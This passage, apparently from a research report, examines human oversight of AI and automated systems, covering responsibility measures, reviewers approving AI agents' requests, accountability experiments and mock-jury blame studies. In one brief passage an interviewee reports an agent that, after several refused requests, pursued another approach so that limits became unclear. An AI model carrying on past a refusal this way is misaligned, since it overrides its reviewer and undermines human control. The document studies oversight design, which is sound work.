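Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. If so, nearly everything that makes a supervisor useful also makes it fair to hold her responsible, and a regulator could pursue both aims at once.

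A supervisor who lacks self-control when she needs to intervene can still be to blame if she gave it up earlier, as a drunk driver does. The same reasoning can extend blame to her employer. Sterz and colleagues note that oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles is ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, and whoever designed the job could have known this beforehand.

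*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, draws on research into what makes work motivating. It suggests that designers can encourage fitting intentions by making the supervisor's role satisfying, though they cannot stop someone who means harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A supervisor could meet all of Sterz's conditions and still fail this test, for example by overruling the machine in good faith but usually being wrong.

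Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things oversight might achieve, each harder than the last. In a handover, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means spotting bad output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means relying on the system when it is right and stepping in when it is wrong, so that the human and the system together outperform either alone. When vehicle two stopped and requested help, Parry had a handover with time to think. Vehicle five's late alert was also formally a handover, but it left Parry too little time to take over in practice.

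They also separate real-time oversight from two other kinds. "Systemic" oversight means looking for patterns over days or weeks and changing the system or the working conditions. Compliance oversight means enforcing rules and contracts. A supervisor at a screen cannot do systemic oversight. If vehicles often brake late beside parked lorries, someone has to collect those cases and have the power to change the software or the route.

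### Watching, approving and deciding

The phrase "human in the loop" covers jobs with very different amounts of influence. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify these jobs using computability theory, which studies what programs can calculate in principle. They treat the human as an "oracle", the theory's term for an outside source that a program may consult during a calculation. They count a question to the human as "real" only if different answers leave different sets of possible results, excluding the option of halting the process.

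| Arrangement | What the human can do | Mathematical counterpart | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine finish, or stop it | A total function, whose result depends on the input alone | Accept or reject one proposed route |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, and her answer is the final result | A many-one reduction | Choose among several routes |
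| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions, perhaps without limit, while the machine works in between | A Turing reduction | Help settle the destination, timing and stops as the plan develops |

The mathematics sets an upper limit on a supervisor's influence but doesn't establish whether a person could use it. Twenty yes-or-no questions can single out any of 2²⁰ routes, about a million. In principle the machine could print all of them and ask for one choice at the end, but nobody could read the list. The classification also leaves out timing, so a supervisor with two seconds to halt a vehicle and one with two hours are both trivial monitors. For these reasons, Chiodo and colleagues pair the classification with a list of ways in which oversight fails, including late warnings, confusing displays and fatigue.

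Some cases are also hard to classify. Chiodo and colleagues describe the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe as a trivial monitor, but she could have steered, which would have changed the outcome rather than just stopping the car.

They recommend involved interaction where possible, because it breaks one opaque calculation into smaller ones with a human decision between them. They also see an unavoidable tradeoff. Responsibility is easy to assign when a human gives a single approval at the end. As human and machine take turns more often, the steps become clearer, but it becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused the result.

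"Unavoidable" may be too strong, since an investigator could sometimes rerun the process with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. Making responsibility easy to assign is also a doubtful advantage, because it can produce the crumple zone that Elish describes.

Asking a reviewer more questions can even reduce her control. Going by the Claude Code test, her hundredth answer is worth much less than her first. Extra questions help only if each one calls for knowledge that she has and the machine lacks.

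### Measuring the supervisor's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, put a number on human influence. They use entropy, the measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In the simple case where a machine makes a recommendation, Y, and a human then settles the outcome, Z, the human's share is

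Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the machine's recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The recommendation cannot account for that remainder, so Douer and Meyer attribute it to the human. The full formula also takes into account all the information the machine collected and analysed.

Suppose a machine recommends "stop" half the time and "go" half the time, and the supervisor agrees with it 98 per cent of the time, whichever it recommends. The two outcomes are then equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit and her share is simply H(Z|Y):

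−0.98 × log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 × log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14

If she agrees 80 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72.

| How the supervisor decides | Agreement with the machine | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 100% | 0 |
| Nearly always follows it | 98% | 0.14 |
| Often overrules it | 80% | 0.72 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0 |

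The bottom two rows show why the share cannot measure moral responsibility. A supervisor who decides by tossing a coin scores 1, the maximum, because her decisions don't depend on the machine's advice. But she has also ignored the danger and everything she knows about it, and if she deserves blame, it is for tossing the coin. A supervisor who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome, even though she may have caused every accident on her shift.

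A careful expert who checks each case and agrees with a very good machine 98 per cent of the time gets the same share, 0.14, as someone who approves nearly everything unread. The share is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show whether the supervisor could have prevented a particular injury.

Douer and Meyer call their subject causal responsibility and distinguish it from moral and legal responsibility. They intend their measure of it for designers who want to know in advance whether a human will make much difference. In their model of a weapon that sorts targets from non-targets, the human's share of causal responsibility falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling them apart. This result assumes that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and wants the same results as its designers. The model also leaves out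 time, so the share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model with real behaviour in two laboratory experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with both people's actual share of responsibility and the share they felt they had. The main exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better machine to help them. They followed its advice less than they should have, which gave them a larger share but worse results. A company could therefore raise its supervisors' scores by hiring people who ignore good advice. (The expanded numerator in the paper's first equation subtracts H(X) by mistake. It should subtract H(Y), as the 2018 version does.)

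### Four hundred requests a day

An office supervisor may have less control than Parry, even though she doesn't have to allow for braking distance. Suppose a travel company uses AI agents to issue refunds, change bookings and edit customer records, and names Ruth Hale as their supervisor. The agents send her 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, and she approves or rejects each one. If she took no breaks, she would have 72 seconds per request. A proper check, in which she opens the customer's file and reads the correspondence, takes four minutes, so she can properly check at most 120 of the 400.

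Hale appears to have causal power, because nothing happens without her approval. Her epistemic access is poor for most requests, and her self-control probably declines over the day. The agents track her immediate wish to block a refund but perhaps not the company's broader aim of paying only people who are owed money. In Chiodo's classification, she is a trivial monitor for each request.

Her score on Douer and Meyer's measure depends on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is only whether a request goes ahead, her score is 1, because the agents always recommend "yes" and so explain none of the variation. If the outcome is which action the company takes, her score can be much lower. For example, if the agents choose among 1,024 equally likely actions and she approves 97 per cent of them regardless of what they are, the outcome has about 9.9 bits of uncertainty. Her decisions account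 for about 0.19 of a bit, so her score is about 0.02. The second description is closer to what a customer would care about.

Real reviewers behave much as this example suggests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help, since 70 per cent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The survey's figures are self-reported and cannot show why, but 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. Interviewees and survey respondents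 in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing the information they received because of time pressure, fatigue or the amount of it.

Hale would benefit most from having fewer requests to review. Suppose 4 of the 400 are harmful. If she caught 13.6 per cent of them, as the Claude Code testers did, she would stop about one every two days. The company could instead let 300 small, reversible requests through automatically and send her the other 100, which she could check properly in 6 hours and 40 minutes. If one harmful request were among the 300 and three among the 100, she would stop more than before as long as she caught more than 18 per cent of those three. The benefit depends on how well the requests are sorted, because she would catch none if all four were among the 300.

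She also needs to see what a request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Hale should see the customer's name, the amount, the account that will receive the money and whether the company can get it back. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to let through several of the riskier kinds of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

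A supervisor's authority requires that her refusals hold. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limit. In Chiodo's terms, such a refusal might count as a real answer because it changes what the agent does next, but it gives the reviewer no control. Hale must be able to forbid a result, such as any payment to a new bank account, and to suspend an agent that keeps trying. She should be able to do so without her manager's permission and without losing pay for the delay.

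IMDA advises refusing an action by default when the supervisor is unavailable, which would ease some of the time pressure on Hale. A daily target of 400 would restore that pressure, because she could meet it only by approving most requests without reading them.

These changes would make Hale a better reviewer of individual actions. Baum and colleagues doubt that reviewing actions is the best use of a supervisor's time, because approving every step defeats the purpose of having an agent, and looking for patterns afterwards may come too late. They would have her set the agent's rules and limits before it starts, including when it must stop and ask. She would then inspect the records and revise the rules. People seem to think harder before the agent starts. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out a step.

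An automatic filter could handle many of the individual requests, perhaps better than she can, and she could test it with planted errors. She would then control the rules. If she allowed refunds to new bank accounts without a check and thieves took advantage, it would be fair to ask her why, because she would have had days to think about it and the authority to decide differently. If an agent broke a clear rule in half a second, she could explain the rule, but perhaps only the provider could explain why the agent broke it.

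## Whether being held accountable improves supervision

A supervisor with enough time and authority to catch an error may still not look for it. Those who favor naming a supervisor expect accountability to make her look. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, usually by telling some people that they will have to justify their work and comparing them with people who don't expect to be questioned. The results depend heavily on what people have to answer for and to whom.

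### Answering for accuracy and answering for speed

The best-known test is *Accountability and Automation Bias* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). Students at a flight simulator kept a symbol on a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its danger zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended what to do. Some students expected to explain and justify their overall performance afterwards, while others expected to do so only for the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their tracking of the target, depending on their group. Another group did not expect to be questioned.

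Students who were held accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Being held accountable for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors.

Supervision had plenty of room to improve, since knowing that a machine could be wrong was evidently not enough to make people check it. In the team's 1999 experiment with the same kind of simulator, the aid gave each student six wrong instructions, and Skitka reports in *Automation* that the students followed 3.92 of them on average. The researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges could not. The students even underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when 94 per cent were.

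The type of accountability matters for Ruth Hale, who approves AI agents' requests at the travel company. If her manager judges her by how many of the 400 daily requests she clears, she is accountable for speed, and nothing in the experiment suggests that this would make her catch more errors.

Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals than on students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied pilots flying simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern.

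The researchers found that pattern after the event, so it does not establish that feeling accountable made the pilots careful. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check her instruments. If so, telling a careless pilot that he is accountable might not make him feel accountable or check more often. Pilots also answer to an airline and a regulator, so a conversation with a researcher may have added little to their sense of accountability. A new supervisor from outside such a profession might respond more like the students.

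Two smaller experiments are mildly encouraging. Shah and Bliss, in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, studied 40 people working alongside an AI system and found that accountable people shared more resources with it. Sharing is useful in a joint task, but supervision also requires noticing when the AI is wrong, which is a different skill.

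### Answering for the result or for the decision

Accountability, in the usual psychological definition, is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings or actions to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that it can reduce a bias, leave it alone or make it worse. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when the audience they will face:

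- has views they do not know;
- is interested in accuracy;
- cares about how they decided more than about the result;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

A public inquiry into the pedestrian's broken leg would meet few of these conditions. Parry would know that the audience wanted to hear she had tried to stop vehicle five, and its members would have gathered because of the outcome.

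Researchers have specifically studied the difference between holding people accountable for results and holding them accountable for how they make decisions. Under outcome accountability, Hale's manager would judge her by how much money the company lost on bad refunds. Under process accountability, he would ask whether she had opened the customer's file, what she had looked for and why she had approved the payment.

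People who must answer for a bad result tend to defend the decision behind it, which is one argument for judging the process instead. Simonson and Staw (1992) studied people who had put money into a product that then did badly. Those who expected to answer for how they decided were less inclined to keep funding it than those who expected to answer for the result.

Another argument is based on how rare failures are. The hypothetical supervisor described earlier faces a dangerous failure in 1 per cent of shifts and detects 20 per cent of them with ordinary care or 60 per cent with extra care. Suppose she works 200 shifts a year, and her employer also tests her with 20 planted failures.

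| | Ordinary care | Extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures missed in a year, on average | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Chance of missing none all year | 20% | 45% |
| Planted failures detected, on average | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

More than half of the careful supervisors would miss at least one real failure during the year, and a fifth of the others would have a perfect record, so an employer who looked only at accidents would often punish the wrong person. The planted failures distinguish the two groups much better, and do so before anyone is hurt.

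Process accountability has limits too. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three experiments in which people judged cases from several pieces of information. When each piece counted separately, people who had to answer for their process consistently made better judgements than those who had to answer for their outcomes. This advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, in which the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Having to give reasons seems to help people apply explicit rules but not recognise patterns they cannot put into words.

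Many of Hale's requests are probably of the first kind. A payment above a limit, for example, needs a second look whatever else is true. Fraud may be of the second kind, because a new bank account, a changed email address and an urgent tone each look innocent alone and are suspicious only together. Having to list her reasons might not help her much in spotting fraud.

Employees may also see close questioning about their methods as a sign of distrust. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock warn that laboratory research on the benefits of process accountability has paid too little attention to such workplace relationships.

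### Recent experiments with AI

In the experiment closest to naming a supervisor, Liu and Wu gave Chinese hospital doctors ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*). For each case, the doctor made a diagnosis, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could then revise the diagnosis if the advice differed from it. The experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026, and the analysis covered 96 doctors in four groups of 24.

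Three groups began by acknowledging a statement about how responsibility was divided between doctors and the AI's developers. One statement made the doctor fully responsible and another divided responsibility equally. In the arrangement Liu and Wu call "dynamic", prompts about responsibility appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
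|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Prompts at moments of disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference to accuracy. With only 24 doctors in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. The drop in accuracy when responsibility was shared equally could also be due to chance, but the doctors' confidence clearly became a worse guide to whether they were right. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing diffused responsibility, though they did not measure how responsible the doctors felt.

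The prompts at moments of disagreement improved accuracy by 12.5 points, but responsibility may not have been the reason. The researchers did not ask any group to look again without mentioning responsibility, and a well-timed reminder to think might have worked as well. Doctors in the prompted and equal-sharing groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the others did. The prompted group still scored highest and the equal-sharing group lowest, because accuracy depended on whether doctors changed their minds in the right cases.

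Experiments on office work give more support to accountability. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), report six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees. They conclude that people neglect to check AI output mainly because nobody holds them accountable for checking it, and that they accept false information as a result. Low accountability was more harmful when the task was complex or the workload heavy. Making people answer for the results of their work also weakened the link between neglect and error, so outcome accountability may have some use after all.

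Hale's heavy workload leaves her too little time to check most of her requests properly, and holding her accountable for them will not give her more time.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which users of an AI tool did better when they saw several ratings of each candidate instead of a single score. Emphasising their responsibility for the final decision did not help.

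These findings fit together fairly well if people change their behaviour because they expect a particular conversation. Hale already knows that approving a refund is her decision, so she learns nothing new from a sentence to that effect. If she expects someone to pick five of today's approvals and ask how she checked them, she has a reason to open the files. That would explain why the students improved while the recruiters and the fully responsible doctors did not. It doesn't explain the pilots' results, unless they already expected such conversations with their airlines.

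### Agreeing with the machine and overruling it needlessly

A supervisor who expects to be questioned may focus on justifying decisions instead of making good ones. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises Tetlock's findings that people who know the views of the person they answer to shift their decisions towards those views, and may spend more effort justifying decisions they have already made. It also reports that people who do not know those views consider the evidence more carefully.

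*Do the Right Thing* reports a similar result from a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead the advertising professionals who took part to emphasise the most accurate information. It could also lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

The people an AI system's supervisor answers to have often chosen the system themselves. If Hale's manager bought the agents and has promised savings, she knows which answer he would like. Approving a request also gives her a defence, since she can say she followed the company's own software, whereas she alone would answer for a mistaken refusal. None of the experiments above directly measured this kind of defensive agreement, but the findings on known audiences make it likely. An outside auditor whose opinion of the agents she could not guess would be a better audience than her manager.

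Pressure can also make people overrule a machine they should have followed. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen showed this in 1986 with a simple rule instead of a computer. Students judged from other students' grades who had won honours, and the rule gave the right answer about 70 per cent of the time. Students who could earn money for doing well used the rule less and did worse than students who could earn nothing, apparently because they tried to beat the rule. The experiment used rewards, not blame, but a supervisor anxious to prove her worth might do the same.

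Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects of accountability, including flawed performance evaluations and squandered resources. The finding about squandered resources comes from a 1978 experiment by Adelberg and Batson, in which people who had to account for how they distributed aid used it wastefully when there was too little for everyone. A supervisor's attention can also be too limited to go around. If she has 400 requests to review and must be able to say that she looked at every one, she may glance at them all, when reading the 100 riskiest would prevent more harm.

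### Six actions, or only one

An employer could also try to prevent mistakes by limiting what the supervisor can do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how such limits affect her sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the results of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video, the drone met a critical situation, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the human should take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

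A simulated AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one of the six actions, depending on their group. Its advice was correct by design, so the last remaining action was always the right one, except in the tenth video, where every action led to a crash so that all participants experienced at least one. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

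People who could select only one action felt less morally responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. They decided faster, and they were more accurate over the first nine videos. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another in felt responsibility, accuracy or speed.

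The paper is inconsistent about how participants judged the AI. Its abstract says that ratings of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. The results section confirms this for the developer but reports a statistically significant effect for the AI, with a difference between the group that had one action and the group that had six. A smaller inconsistency is in how often participants rejected every action. The figures for the four groups add up to 50, but the discussion gives 44. On either count, rejections made up less than 2 per cent of decisions.

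The gain in accuracy mostly reflects the quality of the simulated AI, because a person whose only available button is the correct one can go wrong only by not pressing it. The lack of improvement with two actions is more informative. It may mean that participants could already rule out the worst options, since the AI removed those first.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, provided some meaningful choice remains. They warn against "pseudo-choices", which look like choices but cannot affect the outcome. In their last video, nothing participants selected could have saved the drone, yet those with several buttons still felt more responsible than those with one. This complicates the conclusion, because participants' sense of responsibility seems to have depended on the choice they appeared to have. A company could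 therefore make a supervisor feel responsible by giving her controls that do nothing, and if she felt guilty after an accident, that would be poor evidence that she had been in control.

Working with a machine can also increase a person's sense of responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes a tendency to attribute more responsibility to a human when her teammate is an AI rather than another person. In the first of its four experiments, people imagined assessing loan applications with an AI system or a colleague, and then considered a bad result. Because the loans were imagined, the experiment cannot show whether feeling more responsible would make a supervisor read the next application more closely.

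The drone experiment did not test the effect of naming a supervisor either. Faas and colleagues gave every participant the same job and changed only the choices available, so they did not compare people designated as responsible on a form with people who were not.

### From an hour in the laboratory to a year of shifts

Parry's job differs from these experiments most in how rarely anything goes wrong. Students in the 1999 simulator experiment worked for 67 minutes over eight short trials, and the aid failed 12 times, or about once every five and a half minutes. If a dangerous failure occurred in 1 per cent of her eight-hour shifts, Parry would wait an average of 800 hours for one, over 8,000 times as long. Expecting an interview can keep a student alert for an hour, but no experiment described here tested whether the same expectation would keep Parry alert in her fifth month without an incident.

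The stakes were also much lower than Parry's. The students faced an awkward conversation on the same day, and the doctors had no patients to harm. Parry could lose her job and savings if she were prosecuted, but prosecution is unlikely, may come years later, and would involve lawyers who advise her to say little. The greater threat might make her more careful than any student, but it might equally make her conceal near misses, which an experiment without real consequences cannot reveal.

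Two registered experiments should fill part of the gap. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, scheduled for August to October 2026, pays people to count objects in pictures with and without an AI's recommendation, and varies the financial penalty for wrong answers. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), which runs until December 2027, varies people's trust in a forecasting tool and their accountability for its errors. A financial penalty is closer to liability than an interview is, but the counting task involves no long shifts or injuries.

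The grocery company could run a more relevant trial. It could tell a random half of its supervisors that they will have to explain how they handled a sample of alerts, plant simulated failures in everyone's shifts for six months, and compare how many failures each half detects and how often each stops a vehicle unnecessarily. A city with many depots could also require the operations manager to sign for the staffing at some of them, chosen at random. No experiment so far has tested whether a manager who has to sign would hire a second supervisor, because all of them have tested people at the screen.

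## Whether people blame the human too much

Even if Parry had passed every test of her attention, people might still blame her for the pedestrian's broken leg. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone implies that they would, and experiments can test it by asking people about versions of the accident that differ in one detail. Parry may deserve some blame, since she was on duty and did not press stop. But critics of naming a supervisor make the stronger claim that she would get more blame than her control over the vehicle warrants. An experiment can test that claim only if it has a benchmark for how much blame is fair.

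### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked Americans about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In the main scenarios, the car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, whose job was to watch and intervene if the primary driver made an error. Either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

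In some crashes, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever driver made the mistake. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating, while whether the driver was human made no reliable difference.

In other crashes, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve away, so both made a mistake. When one driver was a person and the other a machine, participants in all five studies blamed the person more.

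| Study | Participants in the comparison | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas in which either one or five people would die | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The fifth study is the best guide to public opinion, and it found only a small gap between blame for the human and blame for the machine. Both scored in the upper sixties, so people largely blamed both. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary. The first two studies support that warning much better than the fifth does.

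The gap also came mainly from leniency towards the machine. In the first study, a machine in the primary role scored 68 when its partner was another machine but 57 when its partner was a person, although it behaved the same way in both cases. In the second, a fully automated car scored 76, compared with 60 for a machine that drove while a person watched. These results are better evidence that a human supervisor shields the machine and its maker from blame than that people treat the supervisor harshly.

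Participants also did not single out the supervisor for having the last chance to act. In every study, being the secondary driver raised or lowered the ratings by less than 7 points. But in the crash descriptions, the secondary driver simply failed to swerve, so the studies did not test whether people would make allowances for someone with two seconds to react and five other vehicles to watch.

### Taking over from a machine

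In the first experiment in legal scholar Joseph Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022), 30 Americans eligible for jury service read 16 short reports of crashes that happened after a car's AI told the driver to take over. Participants marked who was at fault on a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI". The average was 12.5. It hardly changed when Avery asked new groups to choose between the driver and the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that created the AI (15.4).

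Avery uses the term "fumble bias" for people's tendency to put most of the fault on the human who received control in a handoff, even if she was so disadvantaged that she probably could not have met the legal standard of care, which is the care a reasonable person would have taken. He bases that judgement on earlier research into human performance, including takeover studies by Eriksson and Stanton and by Merat and colleagues.

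He did not test whether the drivers in his own crash reports could have done better, and the research he cites does little to excuse half of them. In eight of the 16 crashes, the driver had been in control for between ten minutes and an hour. One driver hit another vehicle while changing lanes after driving for an hour. The reports also describe no mistake by the AI, which had recognised its limits and signalled for help. Blaming the driver in such a case seems like common sense.

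Averaging the results separately for early and late crashes shows that participants took some account of timing.

| Other end of the scale | Average score, crash soon after the handoff | Average score, crash 10 to 60 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| The AI's developers | 20.3 | 4.6 |
| The company that created the AI | 21.6 | 9.1 |

The report most like Parry's accident describes hours of automated driving, then a very heavy rainstorm and a crash moments after the handoff. It produced the highest scores: 27 for the AI, 36 for the developers and 33 for the company. Participants still leaned towards blaming the driver, but the developers' score was no longer reliably different from an equal split once Avery corrected for the number of tests.

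Avery's second experiment has a better benchmark because it compares the machine with a human in the same role. He told 130 people about a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery. An adviser rated the man a high risk and recommended bail of $40,000, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The judge agreed, and the man spent significant time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Researchers later concluded that racial bias might have affected the decision. Half the participants were told that the adviser was an AI, and the other half that it was a human expert with the same record.

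Participants divided fault on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser). Their ratings averaged 46.8 when the adviser was a human expert and 37.6 when it was an AI. Replacing the expert with an AI therefore shifted about 9 points of fault to the judge, who had done exactly the same thing in both cases. Participants also thought the AI had much less of the moral capacity the task required, and they tended slightly to assign more fault to whoever had more of it.

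This does not show that they treated the judge unfairly. If a machine cannot really be at fault, its share of the blame has to go to someone else or disappear. The developers might have deserved it, but the scale included only the judge and the AI.

In a follow-up with 80 people, Avery told half of them that such systems set people up to fail and that any judge would have been highly unlikely to catch the error. The average rose from 38 to 49, almost an equal split. He presents this as evidence that education might reduce the bias. But he also told this group that the judge had no way of finding out whether the AI was wrong, which is a new fact about the case. People who blame her less after learning it are applying the control condition correctly. Some of the extra blame may therefore come from overestimating what a supervisor can do, which a clear account of her working conditions could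 correct.

### Doctors who follow or overrule AI

Mock-jury studies in medicine come closer to a legal verdict, although participants usually answer alone and online. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, 1,334 American adults considered a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports some of the results. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells AI radiology software, reports others.

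A 2026 study in *Nature Health* tested whether the order of work matters. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding. She read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. AJMC (2026) reports that 74 of 140 participants sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan twice. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, participants were almost 50 per cent more likely to do so when she read it once, which implies a share of roughly three-quarters.

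| What jurors learned about the missed brain bleed | Study | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 2025 | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 2025 | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and a stated share of its "normal" results are wrong | 2025 | About a third |
| The AI detected it | 2025 | 72.9% |
| The AI detected it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 2026 | Roughly three-quarters |
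| The AI detected it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 2026 | 52.9% |

The difference was similar in the lung cancer case, where 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer and 63.5 per cent did when the AI had missed it too.

When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, her risk of losing did not increase. It may have fallen slightly, though the six-point difference from working without AI could easily be chance. Jurors were harsher when the AI had been right. Some added harshness is reasonable, because a correct warning gave her another chance to find the bleed. How much depends on how often the software raises false alarms, since a doctor has less reason to trust a warning that is usually wrong.

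The 2026 result is harder to explain by control. The radiologist who read the scan twice had two chances to find the bleed, the second with the AI's warning, yet jurors treated her more leniently than the one who read it once. They probably took the first, independent reading as a sign of care. A hospital could adopt double reading to protect its doctors from lawsuits, but the verdicts do not show that double reading would find more bleeds.

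All these jurors judged only the doctor and could not assign part of the fault to the software company. The studies therefore show how AI changes a doctor's risk, but not whether people blame the doctor more than the machine.

Another pair of experiments concerns treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. American adults rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and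 extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US rating, 2020 data | US rating, 2023 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed with the doctor | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Recommended the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | Agreed with the doctor | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual | Recommended the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

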